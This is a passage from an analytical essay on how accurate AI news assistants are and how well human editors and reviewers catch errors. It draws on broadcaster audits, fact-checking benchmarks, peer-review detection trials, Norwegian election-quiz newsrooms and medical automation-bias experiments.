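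The assistants had most difficulty with stories that had changed quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Some of the earthquake answers mentioned an early United States Geological Survey estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Perplexity called these unconfirmed figures, which suggested that the deaths had been counted. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the estimate came from a forecasting model, which gave a 35% probability to a toll in that range. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found more generally that assistants combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

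### When there is nothing to find

Assistants rarely decline to answer. In the full study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found a larger change in its audits, which the EBU and BBC quote. Chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024, but a year later, after they had begun searching the web, they always answered. Desmarais (2025) reported in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that by then one in three answers from the ten most popular chatbots contained false information. NewsGuard attributed the increase in false answers partly to the loss of refusals. Search gives a model material on almost any subject, even when the only source it finds is a poor one.

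An AI assistant can also treat missing coverage as a denial. Perplexity found nothing on the site of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to GPB he had not, although GPB had said nothing either way. Assistants also sometimes report that coverage doesn't exist when it does. ChatGPT, for example, claimed that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the World Cup.

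These gaps may be wider in everyday use than they were in the test. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from reading their sites, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers and restored them afterwards. If a reporter had asked the same questions a week later, the assistant would have been unable to read much of the best public reporting. The 30 questions also favoured the assistants, because the organisers chose the ones that the most broadcasters had covered.

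### Has it got better?

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results can be roughly compared over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to put down to chance. The fall in serious inaccuracy, from 31% to 25%, could well be chance with samples of this size. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, a clear improvement, but Gemini's sourcing barely changed.

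The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which probably hides some of the progress. But the organisers of the second round had to set the questions further in advance, so it included fewer developing stories, which are harder for the assistants.

All these figures describe products from the middle of 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an account of an EBU event at the United Nations in July 2026, still gave the 45% figure.

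Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more recent models. It is the first report from the British fact-checking charity's benchmark of AI chatbots. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and marked the answers by hand. They checked whether answers were true, open about their sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on questions that matter to democracy. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

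The results were mixed, but better than the EBU's headline suggests. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The recurring weakness was that models presented old information as current. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. A model can easily make this error when it relies on an accurate page about one of the four.

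In *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the Turkish news channel TRT Haber named the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reported several of their wrong answers. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

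If a model gets a fact wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, it was able to produce the correct answer, so Sunday's error probably came from what the search returned or what the model took from it. A reporter can easily find unstable answers by asking again on another day, but this won't catch an old figure that comes back every time.

It can be hard to tell whether an error comes from a bad source or from misuse of a good one. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact found that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure for January to June included people who arrived on 1 August. Both source figures were correct. An editor who searched for 12,210 would find it on neither source page and would have to reconstruct the calculation to see what was wrong.

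### Adding one good page

An audit can't easily separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the model, because it measures only their combined effect. In a different trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact came closer to separating them. Before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. They asked the same question again after the article was online, when at least one reliable page on the subject existed.

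Over five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the relevant fact check was published and 6 after. Most concerned pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window was real, and all three corrected their answers after the fact check was published. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called it real.

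Unreliable pages also led to errors. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. It linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact debunks.

The drop from 33 errors to 6 overstates the effect of a single article. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact didn't hold back its fact checks on some claims for comparison. The error rate is also unknown because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. Where a model cited the new article, though, the article was very likely the reason the error disappeared. Where the error remained, it isn't clear whether the model failed to find the article or found it and still repeated the error.

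OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached ChatGPT through its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its own retest on the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims. OpenAI's objection is fair, and anyone using these results should remember it. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors, when there were already fact checks to find. A reporter working on a breaking story has to ask before any fact checks exist.

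### Credibility or a good match?

Yle's journalists complained that assistants treated all sources as equally reliable, putting blogs and social media posts beside established news organisations. Other broadcasters reported that the sources used included an eBay listing, in an answer about Chinese exports, and a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. When asked why East Germany votes for the AfD party, ChatGPT based part of its answer on a Reddit thread with a closely matching title, "Why is East Germany so obsessed with the AfD?"

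A study by the start-up Forum AI supports the same conclusion. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Straits Times, May 2026). The chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of the answers on foreign policy. ChatGPT did so in 51%. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its judgements of accuracy and bias need independent confirmation. It is easier to check whether an answer links to RT, but such a link isn't always a fault, because RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government wants people to believe.

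One would expect this from a system that chooses pages mainly by how well they match the question. But an assistant may also cite Reddit because the better pages are behind paywalls or closed to AI companies. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. The EBU and BBC suggest this may be because Radio-Canada's parent company was one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher would have to give one model the same article under different publishers' names and see whether the answer changed.

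Zahraei and colleagues found that models reject some claims because of their content, whoever published them. This gives some protection against an absurd page, but none against Ben Black's roundabouts, which nobody had a reason to doubt.

### A closed collection of articles

A newsroom can avoid much of this by choosing the sources itself. ChatEurope (2026), a group of European media organisations led by the news agency Agence France-Presse, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the European Union using only its partners' articles, and links to those it used. The partners publish in seven languages, and the chatbot answers in 24. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team has described what it learned from them, but this account comes from the EU-funded project itself and includes no measured error rate.

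The team mainly concluded that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. They also had to get the model to rely on the articles instead of its general knowledge, which was harder than choosing them. The team began with the fastest model available, found that its answers left out details from the articles, and switched to a slower one that did noticeably better. Translation and transcription still introduce errors, especially in the names of people and places, and better articles won't remove them.

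Even a carefully chosen collection can contain out-of-date articles. The article Copilot used about the Oxford vaccine trial came from the BBC and would have passed any check on the publisher. ChatEurope found that its chatbot did best when a question named a subject, a place and a period. When a question was more general, the chatbot was more likely to draw on articles from a different period than the user had in mind. A reporter can reduce that risk by putting dates in the question, and an editor can check the dates of the linked articles before reading anything else.

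Many of ChatEurope's users wanted advice about their own circumstances, such as how a rule applied to them after a move to another EU country or what pension they could claim. Even an accurate news article about the rule may not answer their question. Only about 1% of the questions were explicit requests to check a fact or a rumour, so 16 months of use provide little evidence of how well it would help a reporter check one.

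Limiting the sources in this way lowers *S*, but it can raise *M*. A closed collection has many more gaps than the open web, and models often invent answers to questions that their documents don't cover. If the imaginary newspaper restricted its assistant to its own archive, the copied prank from the national site would be gone, but the archive would still contain the paper's own April Fools' stories and any old reports that it had corrected somewhere else. If the assistant answered that the archive had no record of a councillor resigning, the editor would still have to find out whether the paper had been covering the council that week.

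## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

People who use language models check some answers, skip others and put off checking the rest. They can't catch errors in answers they never check, so the catch rate depends partly on what prompts them to check.

### What makes people check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for half an hour each. The participants thought aloud as they worked on tasks they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding papers on a topic or summarising a paper. They learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

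Participants often checked AI output because it clashed with something they already knew. One noticed that ChatGPT had merged two items from a list in a paper. Another felt that a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors and went back to the original. Two people checked claims because the wording was so bold. Two others became suspicious when an answer cited no more than five references in the text but listed far more at the end.

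When nothing clashed, participants weighed the effort of checking against the value of being right. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary had GPT-4 where the paper had GPT-4V, a version that can read images, and left it because the difference didn't matter to her. That was sensible for her own notes, but the mistake will still be there if she later copies them into a paper. Six participants, including her, put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come. In a newsroom, the check can also be missed if the reporter leaves it to an editor who assumes the reporter has done it.

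Distrust didn't reliably lead to checking either. Nine participants said they didn't trust language models but used them anyway. One, who had received inaccurate quotations before, checked the second quotation that ChatGPT gave her from a paper, but not the first or the next two. The quotation she checked joined parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph, and she judged it correct. A newspaper editor would want at least an ellipsis, and many newspapers would call it a misquotation.

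The study is better evidence of why people check than of how often they do. Visani Scozzi and colleagues chose tasks that offered something to verify, which probably increased the amount of checking. The researchers also couldn't see most quick decisions not to check, because people made them silently.

### How the checks went

Most often, participants opened the source and looked for the claim. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, then searched for "mind perception" and found the passage. Searching failed for others because the model had rephrased the idea or because they had forgotten the exact wording by the time they opened the paper.

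Another participant asked ChatGPT three times for sources on a little-studied subject. It gave her invented, perfectly formatted academic references, along with the same two partly relevant links. She looked for one of the references on the linked page and in Google Scholar and found it in neither. Visani Scozzi and colleagues list this search among the strategies that failed. It did leave her without a source, but it worked as a check because it showed that the reference was invented.

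Checking can also make people reject sound material. One participant opened a paper in Consensus, a search tool for research. The tool had wrongly labelled the paper a systematic review, and he believed the label and discarded the paper because he didn't want reviews. The formula doesn't count such mistakes, even though a reporter can lose a good source this way.

Some participants compared the answers of two chatbots, and one was reassured when Gemini and ChatGPT agreed. Such agreement has the same weakness as the three pages about Cwmbran's roundabouts, because both models may have relied on the same bad source. Another participant, who didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic, ran the calculation himself in a programming tool. His result was independent evidence because it could have contradicted ChatGPT's.

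Answers that opened by rephrasing the question misled several people. A researcher looking for papers on storytelling in health design read a first paragraph that mentioned storytelling and only later realised that the papers below it weren't about storytelling. He reread his own questions to see whether the mistake was his. One participant had started ignoring the first paragraph, which is easy to do and seems a good habit for editors too.

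### What readers caught before AI

We can't calculate a catch rate from any of this, because nobody knew how many errors the answers contained. Researchers need a text whose errors they have already counted. Medical journals have used such texts to test peer reviewers, the specialists who assess a paper before publication.

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Having to sign their reports made no significant difference to how well reviewers did, and neither did not knowing who had written the paper. Reviewers who signed found 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses, depending on the group, and those who didn't found 1.9 or 2.1. This gives some reason to doubt that accountability makes reviewers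 more careful, although signing a report for a journal carries much less risk than putting a byline on a false story.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent the papers one after another to 607 reviewers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individuals varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review. Some reviewers received training between papers, face to face or from a self-study package, but it helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that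 training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors.

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of a heart treatment. The published study already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't both be true. One table reported a feature in 18.1% of 200 patients, which is impossible because any percentage of 200 patients must be a multiple of 0.5. Another gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

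| Study | Readers | Errors in the text | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 221 peer reviewers | 8 planted weaknesses | About 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 peer reviewers per paper | 9 planted major errors per paper | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| Cole and colleagues | 260 readers, half of them medical students | 39 existing discrepancies | 4.7% |

Cole's readers had the lowest catch rate, although they knew they were looking for errors and could have found many of them with simple arithmetic. The large number of students explains only part of this, because the median non-student also found none. The readers' accounts of what they did offer a better explanation. Only 30% said they looked for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or working out what the study concluded. They were reading the tables for their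 meaning, as people normally do, and could do so despite the discrepancies.

The peer reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But underreporting can't account for most of the missed errors, because in the *BMJ* trial the reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did.

In all three experiments, people read a text without its sources, which is the quickest of the three checks available to the editor in the imaginary newsroom. An editor who compares a draft with its sources could do much better. The earlier illustration assumed that she found 75% of added errors. If she only read the draft, and did as well as the reviewers in the first *BMJ* paper, she would find 29%, and an average of 1.4 of the two added errors would reach print instead of 0.5.

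A second reader helps, but less than one might expect, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If two readers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find $1 - 0.71^2$, or about 50%, of the errors. But suppose half of all readers find one error and 8% find another, which also averages 29%. Two readers then have a 75% chance of finding the first and a 15% chance of finding the second, an average of only 45%. None of the 260 readers noticed that the heart study implied a score of −24.8 for one patient on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4. Between them, though, the readers found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed.

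None of these readers was a news editor or was reading AI text. The 271 journalists who rated AI answers for the EBU and BBC are a closer match on both counts, but the study included no planted errors, so it can't show how many they missed. Accuracy also differs from catch rate. Unassisted raters in a Google DeepMind study reached 75.1% accuracy, but a rater who approved every statement would be 75% accurate if a quarter of them were false, while catching no errors. A newsroom could measure its own catch rate fairly easily by planting a few errors in drafts and removing any that remain before publication.

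### Which errors get through

The reviewers in the *BMJ* trial were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. The reviewers were particularly bad at spotting errors about the study's context. Cole's readers most often noticed that the two groups of patients differed in heart function before treatment began, but 82% missed it. Medical training teaches people to look for biased randomisation and for differences between groups, which is probably why reviewers and readers caught these faults most often.

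Language models add errors that few editors learned to look for in human copy. The experiments on peer reviewers and journal readers don't give separate catch rates for invented references, false quotations or lost attributions, but we can still describe what an editor has to do to find each one and where that check is likely to go wrong.

| Error | What the editor has to do | How she can still miss it |
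|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Find the figure in the source or redo the sum | A wrong number looks as normal as a right one |
| Invented reference | Search for the title and open the page | She takes a dead link for a page that has moved |
| False quotation | Search the source for the exact words | She finds half of it and assumes the rest is there too |
| Omission | Read the source, then look for what the draft lacks | She reads only the draft, which contains nothing to search for |
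| Lost attribution | Find who made the claim in the source | She finds the words and doesn't look at who said them |

An editor can find an invented reference by looking it up, even if she doesn't understand its subject, so there is little excuse for publishing one. Omissions are much harder to find, because she has to go through the source and look for what the draft left out, while people usually check copy by starting from the draft.

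Peer reviewers do poorly with omissions too. According to *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, Hopewell and colleagues found that reviewers failed to detect important gaps in how papers reported trials, and requested relatively minor changes. In only 10% of the manuscripts, reviewers prompted the authors to add an explanation of how the next patient's treatment was kept hidden from the people enrolling patients. Some of the other papers may already have explained this, so 10% isn't the share of omissions that reviewers caught.

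### Does good prose hide errors?

People often attribute these misses to fluent, confident wording. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics assess answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The chatbots answered 23 questions over three rounds, and the last six questions were traps, for example about events that had never happened. Two other members of the team completed the same forms and then analysed what the three had written.

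The assessors tended to reward length and a large number of references, even unreliable ones. They seldom objected to irrelevant material. Le Chat, a French chatbot, was asked to plan a mid-May trip to Japan for someone who wanted to see the cherry blossom. It suggested three festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be gone. Another question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini said there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and none of the three assessors objected.

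This is weak evidence that polished prose hides errors. The assessors never saw the same mistake in both a polished and a clumsy answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the prose from how hard the mistake was to spot. All three assessors also belonged to the research team. Oliveira and colleagues cite stronger support from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that expressions of certainty and longer answers raised people's trust in a model regardless of the quality of the answer. That finding is about trust rather than missed errors, but people who trust an answer more are likely to miss more of its errors.

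The researchers who took part in the think-aloud study reacted differently to polish. One liked neatly formatted references, while another was wary of them because she had seen ChatGPT invent references before. Two people checked statements because they were boldly worded. So assertive wording probably does most harm to readers who haven't yet learned to distrust it, and an editor can use it as a cue by checking the most confident sentence in a draft first.

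### When errors are rare

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for days may stop looking carefully. The best-known evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is uncertain how far this applies to reading, because a screener can recognize a knife from the image alone, while an editor may have to open another document to tell a false sentence from a true one. The effect on effort probably does carry over, since both the screener and the editor come to expect to find nothing.

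The researcher who checked one quotation and skipped the next two behaved this way. But spot checks often miss rare errors even when the editor stays attentive. If 5% of a model's quotations are false, an editor who checks five at random will find all five correct 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). If only one of the fifty quotations in a draft is false, checking five gives her a 10% chance of looking at the false one.

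However, rarity can't explain the older results. The heart study had 39 discrepancies in a few tables and figures, and most readers still found none. Each *BMJ* paper contained 14 planted errors. If rarity does lower the catch rate in reading, reviewers may catch a single error in a good model's draft less often than they caught errors in these experiments.

### How much does time help?

Lack of time seems to explain only part of why readers missed discrepancies. Cole's readers spent a median of 20 minutes, as long as the editor in the imaginary newsroom has for her whole review. Those who spent longer found more, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match) and may partly reflect readers who kept going because they had started to find things. Even people who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

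The *BMJ* reviewers took far longer. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review that pooled trials of this kind, reports an average of 117 minutes per paper for reviewers with training and 109 for those without. In nearly two hours, the reviewers found about three of nine major errors.

An extra hour can make a big difference if the editor uses it for a different kind of check, but more of the same reading is unlikely to change much. Cole and colleagues found 37 of the 39 discrepancies through prolonged analysis before they recruited anyone. The equivalent for an editor is to recalculate the percentages and open every source, which is rarely possible in twenty minutes. Under a deadline, it therefore makes sense to properly check the few claims that would do the most damage if they were false, and to read the rest of the draft quickly.

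### Editing for style

Style is easier to judge from the page alone. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers agreed on seven kinds of flaw, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Eighteen of them then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, about 7.6 per paragraph. When experts later compared versions, they mostly preferred those edited by writers to those edited by models, and both to the unedited text.

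That isn't a catch rate, because nobody had counted the flaws beforehand. There may be no correct count for style, since writers who agree that clichés are bad may still mark different phrases. Still, a writer can spot a cliché just by reading the sentence, while an editor has to check the source to see that the model has dropped the name of the person who made a claim.

An editor with twenty minutes to review a draft can easily spend them all on visible faults such as clichés. Cutting the clichés improves the draft, but it may also make a false claim more convincing to the next reader. If she doesn't have time for both, she should check the facts first, because factual errors may need a published correction and clichés rarely do.

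Good stylistic editing can even add errors. In one example in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, a model describes a woman and her father visiting a Japanese restaurant, where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The edited version replaces this with a plain mention of their regular father-daughter dinner and adds that they have been coming for two years, since her mother died. The instruction to the model didn't mention her mother's death. A short story needs this kind of specific detail, but in a newspaper profile the editor would have added an error, unless the detail came from the reporter's notes.

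## Does experience or subject knowledge make a better reviewer?

The professional writers who repaired the models' prose had spent years learning to recognise bad sentences. Newsrooms often hope that years in journalism help editors just as much in recognising false ones. They call this "judgement", a word that covers at least three abilities. An editor who knows the subject can notice that a claim is wrong or slanted without opening a source. One who is skilled at checking can find the right passage in a source and see exactly what it supports. One who knows how language models fail can guess which sentences to check, such as an opinion that may be missing its attribution.

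A reviewer may have one of these abilities without the others. A young reporter may understand the models better than the political editor does but know less about the tax system. In the heart study, even published researchers missed most of the discrepancies. The three abilities also help catch different errors. Comparing a draft with its sources can catch only added errors, while subject knowledge can also expose inherited ones.

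### An election quiz in four newsrooms

Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, followed four Norwegian news organisations, the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet, through the parliamentary election of September 2025. They held 13 interviews with nine people between January and November. They interviewed four managers in charge of AI both before and after the election. The other five people were journalists who worked on the party quizzes, in which voters answer questions about political issues and learn which parties agree with them. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

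In January the managers had bigger plans. Three of the newsrooms wanted to replace the quizzes with chatbots, but dropped the idea because the answers weren't accurate enough and readers showed little interest. NRK and TV2 hoped to fact-check politicians during live debates. NRK's manager estimated that a debate contains perhaps 300 claims, of which three are worth checking. The system couldn't identify those three, so choosing what to check still required a journalist.

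The newsrooms went back to ordinary quizzes, but this time most of the journalists used AI extensively to make them. At VG, Dagbladet and TV2, the people responsible had never made a quiz before and had little experience of political journalism. TV2 gave the job to a student intern who had been active in politics outside journalism. She had training in judging AI output critically, and used two tools to search and summarise the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong but didn't always check answers that looked right, so four or five errors got into the quiz. She told the researchers that she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

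The doctoral students and researchers in the think-aloud study also tended to check when something clashed with what they knew. A reviewer who knows less about the subject notices fewer clashes, so she may catch fewer problems even if she is careful and knows how to check. One question the AI wrote for TV2 used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to argue against it. The intern saw nothing wrong with the phrase, but she removed it after she sent the quiz round for comments and an economics journalist recognised it. If the phrase came from a party's own programme, comparing the question with its source would have shown no discrepancy.

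An experienced journalist at NRK had planned to use the broadcaster's internal chatbot heavily. He gave it up because it made errors, some of them serious, and correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already added parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to save time, which left him with "an insane amount of work".

The most experienced quiz maker used AI the least. He may have seen errors that the others missed, but the newsrooms also used different tools. The intern preferred NotebookLM because it gave clear references to the party programmes, and NRK's chatbot may have been worse at the job. Each newsroom had only one or two quiz makers, so the interviews can't show whether the difference came from the person or the tool.

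### The Catch-22

Reisjå and Løvlie argue that newsrooms using AI risk losing the subject knowledge they rely on to catch its errors. Journalists gain that knowledge by working on a subject. If AI does more of the work, experienced journalists get out of practice and junior ones never learn, until the newsroom can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. Part of the argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that people lose skills they don't use regularly.

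They use the wealth-tax question to show how this could happen. The economics journalist had time to read the quiz, the intern trusted a colleague's knowledge, and TV2 still employed someone who had that knowledge. AI could weaken all three conditions. Newsrooms adopt it largely to save time, and may then expect fewer people to produce more. VG told its journalists to run new ideas past an AI service before discussing them with a colleague. At Dagbladet, the quiz maker had compared answers from two AI systems and checked the facts where they disagreed, a method that misses any mistake the two systems share. He didn't know whether the colleagues who checked his work had used AI to do it. The newsrooms were also labelling AI use less clearly for readers.

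The interviews make the mechanism believable, but they don't show how strong it is. Nobody in the study lost a skill. The intern had never known much about economic policy, and she believed she got the job because TV2 needed its political journalists elsewhere. Reisjå and Løvlie think the newsroom might not have given her the job without AI, which is plausible but hard to prove. They also don't compare the number of errors with earlier quizzes made by hand, so we can't tell whether four or five errors was unusual. Ten months is also a short time to see expertise decline. Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK and had previously worked at VG, which helped her get access but could also have affected how she read the interviews. Løvlie had no connection with the interviewees.

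Dodds and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from their Dutch interviews, that AI complements human expertise and doesn't replace it. They describe "controlled change", in which journalists protect their authority by setting the terms on which they use AI. The newsrooms kept revising their guidelines as they learned more. They tried tools out in small groups, and staff at one newsroom drew up a wish list for the IT department. Interviewees were also critical of what the tools could do, and one editor-in-chief put accuracy and care ahead of speed.

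Some of this also applies to Norway. All four newsrooms had guidelines and training, and they abandoned their chatbots when the quality was too low. Reisjå and Løvlie acknowledge this, but they see the TV2 quiz as a case where AI partly replaced expertise.

In mid-2023 the Dutch journalists were still writing rules and experimenting, while by autumn 2025 the Norwegians had published something and could describe what went wrong. Before the election, the Norwegian managers had sounded much like the Dutch. Dagbladet's manager said in January that reporters had to know any story they put into the AI and carefully review everything that came out. Controlled change may therefore describe what newsrooms intend better than what they manage during a busy campaign, although the two countries' newsrooms could also just differ. Both studies depend on what people said about their own work. One Dutch journalist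 shared the later worry about skill, and warned that it is very hard to go back once you have handed your creativity to an AI system.

### Wrong advice, by level of experience

To measure how much expertise helps, researchers have to give the same wrong advice to people with different levels of expertise. Medical researchers have done this, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews their work. In the clearest experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

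| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Expertise reduced automation bias here but didn't remove it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped about two fifths less for the very experienced radiologists than for the inexperienced ones, but the very experienced still got more than half of the ratings wrong. Moderate experience made very little difference.

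All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, and differed only when the suggestions were wrong. A manager who judged reviewers by their results with a tool that is usually right would therefore see little reason to prefer a veteran to an intern.

The sizes of these drops don't apply directly to hospitals, and they apply even less to newsrooms. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the table compares their results with good and bad advice but doesn't show how they would have done without any. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than in systems that hospitals use, and the answers didn't affect any patient's care.

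Other experiments mostly had similar results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, reports that incorrect AI feedback cut accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students showed the most automation bias, followed by the least experienced doctors. These two groups were also the most likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they were worse than the experienced doctors at telling good advice from bad, as well as more trusting.

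But not every study finds that experience helps. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a literature review, includes 11 studies of whether expertise changed how clinicians used AI advice. In four, experts followed the advice less often than novices. The other seven found no clear relationship. The studies defined "expert" differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

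Reviewers who follow AI advice less often don't necessarily do better, because some of the advice is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. An experienced editor who distrusts AI can make a similar mistake by cutting a true sentence.

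Experience also doesn't stop people from trusting a tool when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. A newspaper's fact-checking tool could have the same effect on an experienced editor who assumed that unmarked paragraphs had been verified.

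### Why knowledge isn't enough

Experts can usually recall relevant facts faster than novices and are better at ignoring irrelevant ones. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, cites research showing both advantages, but also findings that clinicians can show the same biases as everyone else. Subject knowledge doesn't help a reviewer who accepts a plausible suggestion without checking it against what they know.

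In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. That suggests an editor may be as vulnerable to a mistake in clean copy from a reporter she trusts as to one from an AI system.

Sánchez also suggests that some advice is much easier to check than other advice. A doctor can look at a spot that a system marks on an image, but checking a language model's diagnosis can take nearly as much reasoning as reaching one alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use much of its good advice, but the trial didn't measure why. Sánchez's explanation is still a hypothesis,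 though it would also explain why the NRK journalist found it quicker to write his own quiz than to correct the AI's.

### Training people to expect errors

Familiarity with how language models fail might help reviewers catch errors that subject knowledge alone does not. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of them, chosen at random, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician,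 about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

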